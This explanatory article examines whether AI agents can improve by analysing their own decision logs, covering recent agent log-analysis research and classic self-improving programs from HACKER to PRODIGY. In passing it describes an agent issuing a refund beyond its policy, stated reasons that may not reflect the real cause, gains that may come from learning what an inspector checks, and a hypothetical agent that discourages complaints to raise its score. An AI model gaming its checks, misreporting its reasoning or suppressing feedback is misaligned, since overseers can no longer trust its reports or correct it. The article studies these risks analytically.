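# Whether an AI system can improve itself by analysing logs of its own decisions

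## What it means for a system to analyse logs of its own decisions

Many AI systems keep a record of what they do. A system that answers customers or repairs software can store each message it receives, each fact it looks up and each action it takes. A person or a program can later use this record to work out where the system went wrong, and change the system so that it does better next time. When the system does this for itself, it is a kind of self-improvement. Programs have attempted this since the 1970s, and companies now run versions of it on products with real customers. People still disagree about how far it can go, and much of the disagreement is about what a record of decisions contains.

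A *decision log*, or trace, is a stored, time-ordered account of what a system received, considered, did and got back during a task. Most of the systems at issue today are *agents*, language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a database query or a payment function and reading each result before choosing the next step. The instructions, tools, memory and control code around the model form its *harness*, which engineers can change without retraining the model. Learning from the log means repeating four steps: record, diagnose, revise and test.

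### A refund that should have been refused

An invented online shop gives refunds up to 14 days after delivery. Its customer-service agent can look up orders and send money back. On 23 March the agent refunds an order that arrived 20 days earlier, and the log is shown below.

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March, 14:00:02 | Message | The customer wants a refund on order 5127 and is annoyed at having to ask twice |
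| 14:00:05 | Order lookup | Delivered 3 March; record last updated 18 March; price 60 euros |
| 14:00:09 | Stated reason | The order arrived five days ago, which is inside the 14-day window |
| 14:00:11 | Refund call | 60 euros to the customer's card; the payment tool reports success |
| 30 March | Complaint | The accounts team reports a refund outside the window, with no approved exception |

There are five days between 18 March and 23 March, so the agent appears to have counted from the last update instead of the delivery. The table can't confirm this, because the stated reason is text that the model produced before issuing the refund, and it may not match what actually caused the decision. For example, the customer's annoyance may have influenced the refund more than any date did. Researchers call the degree of match between the stated reason and the actual cause *faithfulness*.

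The session ended on 23 March, so the complaint in the last line, unlike the other lines, is in the log only if somebody attaches it a week later.

### Recording

The first step is to record events in a log as they happen. Engineers choose which events to record when they design the system, before anyone knows what will go wrong.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and sorts logging methods by where, what and how they record. A method can record at the level of the whole run, each call to a model or tool, or the exchanges between agents and other components. The log can include the context of the run, the inputs and results of each operation, measurements such as time and token use, the agent's reasoning, and the permissions it acted under. Engineers either build the recorder into the agent's software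 or intercept traffic at an outer boundary, such as a gateway or the operating system.

Current systems are best at recording what they can observe directly. Inputs, outputs, timings and context are common in the logs that Wang and colleagues compare. Reasoning and permissions are rarer, because the agent's software has to be designed to expose them, and the logs often omit the links between one agent's action and another's. Few methods combine a recorder inside the agent with one outside it. The refund log similarly doesn't record whether the agent had authority to make exceptions.

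Even a published example log can lack the detail needed to explain an error. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for the software company JFrog in which each entry has an identifier, a time and a kind, and a finished tool call gets a second entry for its result. In the paper's sample support log, a customer asks for a refund after 20 days and the agent correctly refuses. But the five entries include neither a reasoning step nor the result of the order lookup. If the agent had got the answer wrong, a reader could not have told whether the database returned the wrong date or the model misread the right one.

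Wang and colleagues conclude that a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence, because sufficiency depends on the question being asked, not on the number of fields. For example, a log of every token count and timestamp does not show what the agent had permission to do. Later processing cannot restore what the recorder left out. Some tools reconstruct an agent's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is an inference, not part of the record.

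It seems clear that the log has to hold the steps and not just the final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk, took correct runs and inserted a single fault into each. One such fault was a refund without the required eligibility check, which the payment tool allowed, as a real one would. For four of the six fault types, the reply to the customer stayed identical. A mid-sized language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on type, but it flagged the faultless originals just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. It caught only 18% of the cases where the agent had invented promises in its reply.

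### Diagnosing

Diagnosis takes in the log, any later feedback and the rules in force at the time. Its product is a claim about which recorded step caused the failure and why, known as *fault attribution*. The "why" matters because different causes call for different repairs. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service agent that the delivery company Meituan runs in seven regions, and they sort its confirmed failures by origin. Applied to order 5127, their categories come out roughly like this:

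- The model misread a clear record. The model needs training.
- The written refund policy never said which date starts the clock. Someone should rewrite the policy.
- The lookup tool put the update date where the delivery date belonged. The tool needs repair.
- The accounts team was mistaken, and an exception did exist. The complaint should go, and the agent should stay as it is.
- A timeout or a failed write damaged the record. Engineers should fix the infrastructure and draw no lesson about the agent.

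When they can, Jiang and colleagues rerun the case and vary the model, the policy and the tools separately, because two things can happen together without one causing the other.

All of this is *offline analysis*: it examines the log after the task has ended, when the 60 euros have already been spent, and cannot affect the decisions in it. All sixteen failure-diagnosis methods that Wang and colleagues compare are offline. *Live monitoring* means that a system watches its own processing while it runs, early enough to change the outcome. At the shop, the system would have had to notice the wrong date between 14:00:09 and 14:00:11 and hold back the payment. Reading stored records also counts as live monitoring if it happens early enough to alter the remaining steps. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this by inspecting its own execution history and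 rewriting its harness in the middle of a task.

A *self-model* is a representation that a system holds of its own workings and can use to predict or explain what it does. The log shows that the agent got order 5127 wrong, whereas a self-model would let the agent predict, before it opens the next order, that it is likely to confuse two dates when a record contains both. The distinction can be unclear in practice. Offline analysis could produce a note telling the agent to count from the delivery date, which is a rule about refunds, or a note that the agent tends to misread dates under pressure from a customer, which is already a crude self-model.

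The shop could give the log to the same model in a fresh session, to a different and probably stronger model, or to an engineer. If an engineer reads it and writes the fix, that is ordinary software maintenance. If the same model finds the fault and drafts the correction, "self-improvement" is an accurate term. If a different model does so, the agent has not improved itself, but the larger system of agent and analyst has, so the term applies only if the self includes both. Meituan's system is of this third kind. An outside frontier model inspects the conversations, assigns the causes and writes the corrections, and a person approves each release. Jiang and colleagues call the result self-improving because the agent's own failures supply the training material and a copy of the agent serves as teacher, but they state that it is not autonomous. They did not let the agent diagnose its own failures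 because they feared that it would reinforce its own errors. A system that needs human approval can still count as self-improving, provided that the system generated the change.

An analyst who reads a log afterwards knows more than the agent did at the time. This is the advantage of offline analysis, but it can also mislead. The Meituan procedure cuts each failed conversation at the first wrong decision and allows only corrections that the agent could have justified from what it had seen by then. For order 5127, a correction can rely on "delivery was 20 days ago" but not on "accounts will object on 30 March", because the agent had not yet seen that objection.

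### Revising

Revision uses the diagnosis to turn the current system into a candidate, a changed version that nobody has adopted yet. The change can go in one of three places.

The lightest change is to *stored notes*. An agent may have a memory store of notes that persist between sessions and that it can read and rewrite. The shop's agent could add a note saying that the 14 days run from delivery. Anthropic uses the name *dreaming* for a scheduled process that rereads past sessions and rewrites such notes. A change to the *harness* could make the lookup tool return only the delivery date, or add code that blocks late refunds whatever the model decides. Changing the *weights*, the model's numerical parameters, means training the model on the corrected decision.

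Papers classify these parts of a system differently. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) counts notes as part of the harness and separates only the harness from the weights. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts notes, skills and tools in one class, control code and workflow in a second, and weights in a third. Of the 108 methods it surveys, 51 revise the first class, 43 the second and 14 the third. The preference for changes outside the weights is understandable, because a note is easy to read and delete, whereas a change to the weights can affect many more decisions and is harder to trace or reverse.

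### Testing

The last step tests the candidate on a set of tasks to decide whether to adopt it or keep the old version. This step needs a *verifier*, which is anything that scores a result independently of the system's own assessment, such as a test suite or a known answer. An analyst can also use *off-policy evaluation* to try to estimate, from old logs alone, how a different way of deciding would have performed.

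Skipping the test is risky because an agent can easily apply a lesson from one case to cases it doesn't fit. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful lessons in agents' memories, includes a customer-service agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and then gives them for parcels the customer signed for. An agent can also become too strict, for example by adopting a rule that automatically declines requests from anyone who returns many goods. A shop that corrected its agent after order 5127 would want to know how many valid refunds the new version refuses.

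That gives the whole subject a question one can test. Compared with the same system without log analysis, does later performance on new tasks rise, and at what cost? Zhou and colleagues write the gain as

ΔJ = E[ s(A′, q; B) − s(A, q; B) ]

where A is the old agent, A′ the revised one, q a task from the range in which the revision is supposed to help, B a budget that both agents share, and s the score. E is the average over tasks and over the randomness of each run. The tasks must be new, or the revised agent may only have memorised order 5127. The budget must be equal, or the gain may come from extra attempts. A change in behaviour is not enough either, since the agent may act differently and do no better. For the same reason they hold that storage alone does not count as self-improvement: the agent has to use what it stored, and profit from it.

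*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares methods that extract lessons with two baselines run under the same settings. One baseline keeps nothing between tasks, and the other receives its recent history without any summary. The second baseline is more informative here because if an agent does as well with raw history as with extracted lessons, the extraction has added nothing.

A system can also improve by completing as many tasks at a lower cost. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the self-editing agent of Krentsel and colleagues passed as many new tasks as an otherwise identical agent that could not edit itself, and its model costs were 61% lower. The saving was 43% after including the cost of learning.

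Meituan's results show how much can depend on the verifier. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The rate for the outside model that the agent was meant to replace was 4.60%. The same inspection procedure had also supplied the failures used for training, though from separate cases, so part of the fall may have come from the model learning what the inspection checks for. In a simulation that checks whether a refund or cancellation actually took place, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. Customer satisfaction, however, rose from 4.6 percentage points below the outside model's to 1.7 points above it.

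There are three competing views on what to expect from such tests. The first is that keeping good records and reading them later is enough, and a system needs no running model of itself. The second is that a system must monitor itself while it works. The third is that a system cannot learn anything from a log without outside feedback.

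## The view that keeping and later reading records is enough

Much of the case for this view comes from Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) explains thinking as the joint work of many simple processes, most of which have little access to what the others do. The book is mainly about people. Its conclusion about machines takes up only a few sentences but rests on a longer argument about human memory.

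### From human memory to machine records

Minsky argues that people only ever consult records of the recent past, though they usually suppose that they can observe their thoughts as they have them. *Self-Examination*, a short section of the book, gives the example of a person who has just smiled. The person can truthfully say that they realised it, remember it or were conscious of it only if the processes that produce speech use some record of the smile. *Consciousness* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of a later book, adds that signals take time to travel within a brain, so a part that reports on another part is always reporting on something that has already happened.

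Reading these records while they are in use changes them, because thinking about a thought uses the same short-term memory that held the thought. In *Momentary Mental State*, Minsky concludes that people find it hard to describe their present thoughts because each attempt changes those thoughts.

People use the same memory to solve a problem and to record how they solved it. Solving a hard problem leaves neither time nor space for recording, so the record is thinnest for the thinking most worth studying. Minsky (1998), in *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, suggests that evolution explains this, since ancestors whose problem-solving depended on an accurate picture of its own workings would have thought too slowly to survive.

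Machines need not share these limits. People struggle with a phrase like "the parcel that the courier that the shop that the customer sued hired lost" because they must remember several unfinished clauses at once, and they forget which noun belongs to which verb. A computer program can keep its unfinished jobs in a stack, a type of memory that lets it return to each one in order. In *Losing Track*, which uses a similar example, Minsky points out that evolution fixed the design of the brain, whereas engineers can give machines better records and better ways to examine them. He infers that machines could be far more conscious than people.

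"Conscious" is used here in a narrow sense, meaning roughly that a system has usable records of its own recent activity. The comparison with people also sets a low standard, since Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, holds that people are only very slightly self-aware and that most of what they believe about their own minds is guesswork.

The argument gives a good reason to keep records, but it doesn't directly establish when to read them. In an interview, Minsky describes parts of the brain that remember what other parts did in the last two or three minutes, so that a person who is stuck can see that a method has failed and stop repeating it. This is live monitoring rather than offline analysis. The case for waiting has to come from the two problems with memory, which both arise because work and inspection compete for the same store until the work is over.

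### What a program can read about itself

John McCarthy, another founder of the field, reached a similar conclusion from the design of computers. In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), he argues that programs can have much greater powers of self-awareness than people, because a designer can let a program read every component of its own state and memory. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he had defined a program's consciousness of itself as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. By that definition, an ordinary log already supplies some of what a program needs to be conscious of itself.

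In one of McCarthy's examples, a reasoning program uses a theorem prover written by somebody else and examines the prover's intermediate results. If too many are redundant, it restarts the prover from different initial conditions and forbids sentences of a certain form. McCarthy also wanted a real prover, SNARK, to detect that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. A list of the lemmas would be enough to show this, without any model of how the prover works.

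But a program may read its own state and still learn nothing from it. Engineers could store every number that the refund agent's model computed between 14:00:05 and 14:00:11, and none of them would be labelled "wrong date". McCarthy accepts that low-level machine states are the wrong terms for expressing what a robot knows about its situation, and prefers longer-lasting items such as intentions. Minsky makes the same point about an imagined cap that shows what every neuron in the wearer's head is doing. The cap would be of little use until it also translated its output into terms that suited the wearer.

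### Whether a record can replace a self-model

The claim that a system needs no running model of itself goes further than Minsky's view. He lists models of oneself among the four things that high-level thinking draws on when a person meets an obstacle, along with recent memories, serial processing and symbolic descriptions. He had already held in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that an advanced problem-solver must be able to represent its own goals and resources in order to plan.

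The 1965 paper nevertheless contains what may be the best argument for doing without a separate self-model. A program that can interpret its own code can use itself as its own model. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent tends to confuse two dates. The agent can find out without a description of its own habits by running a copy of itself on fifty test orders that each contain two dates. The result is actual behaviour, whereas a self-model is a simplification that will be reliable for some questions and unreliable for others. The agent can use the log to see that dates are worth testing.

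Some self-knowledge is still needed, as another of McCarthy's examples shows. A machine might know that it will notice whenever its battery is low, or it might know that a sensor is broken and the battery could run low unnoticed. The list of low-battery warnings could be empty in either case. To draw a conclusion from a missing entry, an analyst has to know what the recorder would have captured, which is a fact about the system rather than the run. The refund log contains no entry giving the agent authority to make exceptions, but this means little if nothing in the system records such authority. An analyst who knows whether the system records it already has a small part of a self-model.

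### A part that watches another part

Minsky's design for a mind that watches itself has two parts. The *A-brain* senses and acts on the outside world, while the *B-brain* senses and influences only what happens inside the A-brain. If A seems to be repeating itself, B makes it do something else. If A is occupied with too much detail, B moves it to a higher-level view. If A does something B considers good, B makes A remember it. Minsky suggests in *B-Brains* that the whole system is partly self-aware to the extent that B knows what is happening in A. This design is close to the wider sense of self-improvement, in which the agent and its analyst form one system.

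B can be useful without understanding A's goals, much as a management consultant can assess a client's strategy without knowing every detail of the client's profession. But B may misjudge what it sees. In Minsky's example, an A-brain is adding up a long column of numbers, and B mistakes this for a pointless loop and interrupts it. B can also miss a real error, as order 5127 shows. The agent looked up the order once, gave one reason and made one payment, so a B-brain that knew nothing about refunds would have found no fault. This kind of monitoring suits failures that change the pattern of activity, such as loops and confusion, but a wrong date does not change that pattern.

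Minsky's B-brain intervenes while the A-brain is working, so it is also a form of live monitoring, which has a separate case in its favour. An offline analyst resembles a B-brain that receives only the stored log and can influence the A-brain only through a later revision. Minsky warns that connecting two brains to watch each other too closely might make the whole system unstable, but reading a finished log does not change it.

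Section 6.5 of the book, "Frozen Reflection", proposes storing a mental state for later examination rather than stopping the mind. Minsky observes that a scientist's records are "frozen phenomena", which give the scientist as much time as needed to form a theory, and that a mind would need some memory in which to keep such records safe. He proposes the *K-line*, a hypothetical kind of memory that records which processes were active at a certain moment. Reactivating it returns those processes to their earlier state, and the rest of the mind reacts as though the same events were happening again.

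A K-line would therefore do more than an agent's log. It is closer to a saved checkpoint from which engineers can restart a run. Minsky expects such memories to be incomplete, because a system that recorded every detail of its own state would have to be larger than itself. There is also no foolproof way to know beforehand which details will matter, which makes logs hard to design too.

Minsky discusses stopping a program to examine it two sections earlier, in *Thought-Experiments*. Programmers use debugging programs to examine other programs, but the program under examination might change the debugger. Computers therefore have machinery that freezes the program and stores enough information in a private memory to restart it later as though nothing had happened. Minsky doubts that this would work well for a brain, which runs many processes at once. Freezing one process changes the situation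 for the others, and freezing them all makes it impossible to experiment on how they interact. Logging avoids part of this problem because every process can keep running while it is recorded, but somebody still has to rerun the case to experiment on how the processes interact.

### The regress of models within models

A common objection to complete self-knowledge is that a full model of oneself would have to include a model of itself, then a model of that model, and so on without end. In Minsky's notation, a person M has a model of the world, W\*, which includes a model of the person, M\*. The person can use M\* to answer a question such as how tall they are. To answer a question about what kind of thing they are, they need a further model, M\*\*, which describes M\*.

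Minsky finds no paradox in this. Each inner model can be simpler than the one around it, and the last can be empty. Even a complete self-description is possible, because a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can print its entire description and still carry out other computations of any complexity. The computer scientist John Case illustrates the idea in *Machine Self-Reference* with a robot that has a transparent front. The robot sees its own program in a mirror and copies it onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, it doesn't require an endless series of copies within copies.

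These results concern a system's program, which need not grow as it runs, whereas a record of activity grows with every step, including steps of analysis. If a system had to analyse each step before going on, it would also have to analyse the steps of that analysis, and would never get past the first one. Minsky accepts that this rules out analysing everything from moment to moment, but sees no logical limit to a machine examining all the details of its operation in some previously recorded state, provided it has enough memory. The refund session ended after a handful of steps, so an analyst can spend a thousand steps on it without adding any to the log under examination. The extra memory can be outside the agent, like the robot's board. This also addresses the worry that a system would have to be larger than itself.

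The regress stops only because nobody has to check the analysis in the same pass. The analysis is itself a series of decisions, and some of them may be wrong. If the model that confused 18 March with the delivery date also reads the log, it may repeat the mistake and conclude that the refund was valid. A second pass could examine the first, as Minsky allows for a C-brain that watches the B-brain, but the final pass always goes unexamined. Minsky also notes that, in practice, the memory records eventually become unmanageable.

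This weakens the reply but doesn't defeat it. The system can improve even if the analyst sometimes makes mistakes, and a test on new orders can rule out a bad revision even if nobody checks the reasoning behind it. But extra passes probably add little if the same model makes the same mistake in each one. Meituan reduces this risk by using a different model as the analyst.

### Whether observation changes what it observes

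Reading logs offline allows a simpler answer to the objection that self-observation disturbs what it observes. A decision made on 23 March is over by 30 March, and an analyst can read the log repeatedly without changing it. People can't do this with their own short-term memories because, according to the entry on consciousness in the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, each attempt to examine them distorts them.

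This answer works only if neither the agent nor the analyst can change the log. Minsky's debugger has a private memory for a similar reason. If an agent can edit its log or replaces the original record with its own summary, later readers face much the same problem as a person relying on memory.

Recording can also affect the decision, even though offline analysis of the records cannot. Saving a tool's result after it arrives should not change what the agent does, but asking a language model to write down its reason can, because the model generates each new piece of text from the text before it. The reason given at 14:00:09 was part of the input that produced the refund call at 14:00:11, and the agent might have acted differently if nobody had required a reason. A recorder at an outer boundary avoids this problem, but it can't capture reasoning that never crosses the boundary.

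### Minsky's caveat

Minsky did not think that good records would be enough. After the claim about machine consciousness, *Losing Track* adds that giving machines such information would not automatically enable them to use it for their own development. Twelve years later, Minsky thought that some programs already kept better records of their activity than people do, but were still not nearly as smart as people because they lacked good enough ways to use those records.

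The 1986 passage also warns that the information could do harm. The easier it is for a machine to change itself, the easier it is to wreck itself, and until machines learn to train themselves, such knowledge "might only help them find more ways to fail". Elsewhere in the book, Minsky describes how a person could fail this way, since anyone who could take control of their own pleasure system could reproduce the pleasure of success without accomplishing anything. The refund agent could fail similarly if it learned from order 5127 that complaints lower its score and began to discourage customers and staff from complaining. Minsky left the problem to future designers, who "surely would not build such things unless they found good reasons to".

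## Early programs that learned from traces of their own reasoning

When Minsky published that warning in 1986, researchers had already spent more than a decade building programs that examined their own work and used what they found to change themselves. One of the first came from Minsky's laboratory. The programs worked on small problems involving toy blocks, integrals and short stories, so a reader can follow a single correction from the trace to the revised program.

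### HACKER and the tower of blocks

Gerald Sussman wrote HACKER as a doctoral student at MIT. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes it as a problem solver that gets better with practice. HACKER keeps a library of procedures, indexed by the type of problem each one solves. If none fits a new problem, HACKER writes a new procedure from general knowledge about programming and may add it to the library.

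A new procedure often has a bug. Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report*, works through several examples in a simulated world where a hand moves blocks around a table. The hand can lift only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose that blocks A, B and C are on the table and the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER writes a program that pursues these two goals in the order given and protects each result, so that later steps can't undo it. The run goes wrong as follows:

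1. The hand puts A on B, and the program protects this result.
2. To put B on C, the hand has to lift B, so the top of B must be clear.
3. A is on top of B, so the program tries to move A to the table.
4. That move would undo the protected result, and the run stops with an error called a protection violation.

HACKER then searches back through the unfinished steps for a point where a different choice would have avoided the error. Moving A somewhere other than the table would not help, because any move takes it off B. Making space on C first would not help either, since B would still need a clear top. Only changing the order of the two original goals removes the conflict, because the protection came from achieving the first of them. HACKER therefore rewrites the program to put B on C before it puts A on B. The finished version of HACKER labelled this type of bug "prerequisite clobbers brother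 goal", meaning that preparing for one goal destroys the result of another.

HACKER examines a run that has stopped partway through, so this isn't quite offline analysis. In another of Sussman's examples, it analyses a finished run. The task is to put both A and B on C. By default the hand places A in the middle of C, which leaves no room for B, so HACKER adds a step that pushes A to the edge. The program now works, but it moves A twice in a row. HACKER records this and lets the run finish. It then uses a history list of every move and the step that caused it to change the first step so that A goes to the edge immediately. This saves a move, and it also means that if the task had put another block on A before B arrived, the program would not have had to push both blocks together.

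When Sussman wrote the progress report, HACKER could already write and patch elementary programs, but he had not yet coded the debugging knowledge in these two examples. His evidence is a set of worked examples, and he did not report how many new problems HACKER could solve after practice.

The tower repair also doesn't work from every starting arrangement. Sussman calls the reordered program correct, but it fails if C starts on top of A. The program puts B on C, and then has to move C to clear A, which it can't do without taking B off again. The original order fails too. The solution is to move C to the table before working on either goal, and swapping the two goals doesn't produce that plan. Planning researchers still call this problem the Sussman anomaly. A full trace would show where each attempt failed, but a program that can only reorder goals couldn't use it to find the solution.

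### LEX and the labelling of search steps

While HACKER looked for the cause of a particular error, LEX collected examples of good and bad choices and looked for a rule that separated them. Mitchell, Utgoff and Banerji (1983) applied this method to integration in *Learning by Experimentation*. Like a student who knows every legal move but not which one to try, LEX began with a list of valid operations and had to learn when to use each one.

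One of its problems was ∫ 3x cos x dx. Integration by parts replaces ∫ u dv with uv − ∫ v du, and the solver has to decide which part of the expression to call u. If u is 3x, the solution takes a few steps:

∫ 3x cos x dx = 3x sin x − ∫ 3 sin x dx = 3x sin x + 3 cos x + C

If u is cos x, the operation is equally legal but makes the problem harder:

∫ 3x cos x dx = (3/2)x² cos x + ∫ (3/2)x² sin x dx

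The remaining integral now contains x² instead of x. LEX's solver recorded both branches of the search, and a second component, the critic, examined the record afterwards. The critic labelled the steps on the known solution that took the least computation as good. It labelled a step as bad if it left that path and led to a solution that took much more computation, or to no solution. In this case it labelled the choice of u = 3x as good and u = cos x as bad.

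A third component, the generaliser, turned the labels into a rule. It kept track of the narrowest and broadest rules consistent with the labels so far, a method called a version space. After the good step, the narrowest rule covers only ∫ 3x cos x dx, while the broadest applies integration by parts to any product, with the first factor as u. The bad step eliminates the broadest rule, which would also allow u = cos x when the factors are in the other order. The generaliser might then require u to be a polynomial. If the same choice later works on ∫ 3x sin x dx, the narrowest rule expands to cover 3x times any sine or cosine. A fourth component chose new practice problems that the broadest rule covered but the narrowest did not, such as one with an exponential in place of the cosine.

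The critic could mislabel a step, because the most efficient solution that LEX had found might not be the most efficient one that existed. LEX could reduce this risk by giving the solver more time to explore an unfinished branch. It did not need a person to judge the steps, because it could recognise a solution when no integral sign remained. The operations were all valid, so a poor rule could waste time but not produce a wrong answer.

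LEX could also lack the terms it needed to express the right rule. The integral of cos⁷x can be solved by separating one cosine, rewriting the remaining cos⁶x in terms of sin x, and substituting a new variable for sin x. The same method works for any odd power, but LEX's original vocabulary had no term for odd numbers, so the generaliser could not have expressed this rule however many labelled examples it received. In 1982 Utgoff and Mitchell addressed the problem by working backwards through a successful solution to find what each step required of the one before. This used information in the trace that the labels did not contain, and it produced the missing condition, which the program could add to its vocabulary.

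### PRODIGY and rules that cost more than they save

Steven Minton's work on PRODIGY, a planning program at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that a system can become slower by learning correct lessons from its traces. PRODIGY solved problems by searching through possible plans, choosing at each point which partial plan to extend, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to apply it to.

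PRODIGY's learning component searched the trace for four kinds of event, which Zito-Wolf (1991) lists in *Book Review*: a choice that succeeded, a choice that failed, a choice that undid an earlier result, and a point where only one option worked. HACKER's tower bug would belong to the third kind. PRODIGY then built a proof of why the event had happened and turned the conditions in the proof into a rule for future searches. If it failed to lift a red block because another block was on top, the proof would not mention the colour, so the rule would not either. This method, called *explanation-based learning*, can extract a general rule from a single example, but the program needs a complete and correct theory of its domain.

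The difficulty is that a planner has to check whether a rule applies before it can benefit from it, and it may make thousands of decisions in which the rule doesn't apply. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, argues that a rule is useful only if its total benefits outweigh the total cost of these checks. University of Minnesota Duluth's *Explanation-Based Learning (EBL)*, a set of lecture notes, gives Minton's measure as:

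utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking

The average saving is the time saved when the planner uses the rule, and the frequency is the probability that the rule applies when the planner checks it. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, applies in one check out of 20, and takes 15 milliseconds to check. Its utility is 200 × 0.05 − 15, or −5 milliseconds per check. Over 10,000 checks it wastes 50 seconds, even though the rule is always correct. If a simpler wording cuts the checking time to 6 milliseconds, the utility rises to +4 milliseconds per check, and the rule saves 40 seconds over the same number of checks.

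PRODIGY used both remedies. It simplified new rules to make them faster to check, then monitored them during later problems and discarded those that took more time to check than they were estimated to save. It typically kept only about 20% of its new rules. Zito-Wolf reports that the rules made PRODIGY two to three times faster in block stacking, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. This was close to the performance of rules written by hand. Most of the useful rules came from failures and conflicts between goals, although PRODIGY's method of choosing examples gave it fewer chances to learn from success.

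*Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 1994) analysed a later set of runs on Minton's problems. The table shows the total computing time in seconds for roughly 100 problems in each domain, with a limit of 150 seconds per problem.

| Source of the rules | Blocks | Robot and rooms | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2,182 | 4,347 | 4,391 |
| PRODIGY's traces | 139 | 292 | 1,262 |
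| STATIC | 47 | 226 | 685 |
| Human experts | 46 | 193 | 948 |

The rules learned from traces made PRODIGY between 3 and 16 times faster here, a much larger gain than in Minton's tests. The true gain may be larger, because the planner reached the time limit on 53 problems without the rules and on only 6 with them. The choice of time limit can also determine whether learning appears to help. *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL* (Segre, Elkan and Russell, 1991) gives a hypothetical example with five problems. The learning system takes 19% longer in total when the limit is one second per problem, but is about 20% faster when the limit is three seconds, because it can then finish a hard problem that the other system can't.

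The third row of the table is the strongest evidence against crediting the log. It covers STATIC, a program that Oren Etzioni describes in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990). STATIC derives rules by analysing the definition of the problem domain, without reading any traces, and its rules were faster than the trace-based ones in all three domains. This is possible because PRODIGY's domain theory was complete, so any rule that it could prove from a trace already followed from the theory. PRODIGY therefore learned to use its existing knowledge faster. Zito-Wolf makes the related point that this kind of learning can't absorb anything that existing knowledge doesn't imply.

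A trace can still show which problems occur and how much time each rule saves on them, but PRODIGY estimated these savings poorly. Gratch and DeJong (1992) explain in *COMPOSER* that it estimated a rule's saving from a single example and assumed the same saving every time the rule applied. It also treated rules as independent, so if two rules avoided the same dead end, it could credit each with the full saving. As a result, PRODIGY could keep a set of rules that made the planner up to ten times slower than before learning.

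Gratch and DeJong's system, COMPOSER, tests a new rule without letting it affect the search. The planner only records in the trace where the rule would have applied. Afterwards COMPOSER adds up the time spent on branches that the rule would have avoided and subtracts the time spent checking the rule. It adopts the rule only after enough problems have shown a benefit, with a confidence level of 90% in the experiments. It then discards its statistics on the remaining candidates, because they describe the planner as it was before the new rule was added.

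The researchers compared COMPOSER with several other ways of choosing rules, including PRODIGY's and a version of STATIC's, and COMPOSER performed best in all three test domains. In one domain it adopted no rules, which was better than adopting harmful ones, as earlier work had found both PRODIGY's and STATIC's criteria did there. Training takes longer with COMPOSER because the planner spends time checking each candidate rule before getting any benefit from it.

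### Meta-AQUA and the choice of how to learn

HACKER, LEX and PRODIGY each responded to faults in a fairly fixed way. Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram's *Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that had to choose between several ways to learn. Meta-AQUA read short stories and tried to explain surprising events. As it did so, it stored a trace of its reasoning, including the question it had asked, the knowledge it had used, the explanation it had chosen and what it had expected to happen.

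In the best-known example, Meta-AQUA processes a story in which a police dog at an airport barks at a passenger's luggage. According to the program's stored knowledge, dogs bark only at living things, and do so because they feel threatened. The luggage isn't alive, so the program tries to explain the barking and generates the hypothesis that the luggage threatened the dog. Later in the story, the dog turns out to have detected drugs.

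Meta-AQUA compares the trace of this failure with a library of patterns that describe how reasoning goes wrong. The match shows that the program's concept of what dogs bark at is too narrow, and that it lacked the explanation that dogs may bark because they have detected something. The program turns these faults into *learning goals*, statements of the knowledge it needs, and plans a sequence of learning methods to achieve them. It broadens its concept of barking to include barking at objects, generalises the new explanation, and files both explanations so that it can find the right one next time.

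The order of the repairs matters. If Meta-AQUA files the new explanation under the old definition of barking and then changes the definition, the explanation may become hard to find. Two repairs that each make sense on their own can therefore interfere with each other, as PRODIGY's rules did.

Cox and Ram tested their program on automatically generated stories. They compared the full program with a version that had the same learning methods but no learning goals to order them, and with a version that didn't learn. They scored each version on whether it identified events that needed explaining, produced explanations, and got them right. The full program did best overall. The version without learning goals sometimes did worse than the one that didn't learn, so having a trace and several good learning methods did not guarantee improvement. This is stronger evidence for the value of diagnosis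 than HACKER's examples, because the comparison removed one step and kept the learning methods. But the stories came from a small generated world, and Cox and Ram had written the library of reasoning failures themselves.

### Morgan's traces of planning

Morgan's MIT doctoral thesis, *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems* (2013), combined several of these ideas. Its readers included Minsky, Sussman and Cox, and its design followed a later theory of Minsky's in which higher layers of the mind manage lower ones. Morgan's program again used the world of blocks. Its lower layers controlled a simulated hand, a *deliberative* layer planned what the hand should do, and a *reflective* layer planned how the deliberative layer should think.

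Each planning layer received a stream of events from the layer below and learned what its own actions usually led to. If a plan leaves a block in the wrong place, the deliberative layer can correct its belief about what a movement does to the blocks, and the reflective layer can correct its belief about the decision to use that plan, since the trace connects the outcome to the reasoning that produced it. Both layers learned with version spaces, the method that LEX had used for integrals. For order 5127, the equivalent would be to ask both why the agent chose the wrong date and why it relied on a single order record.

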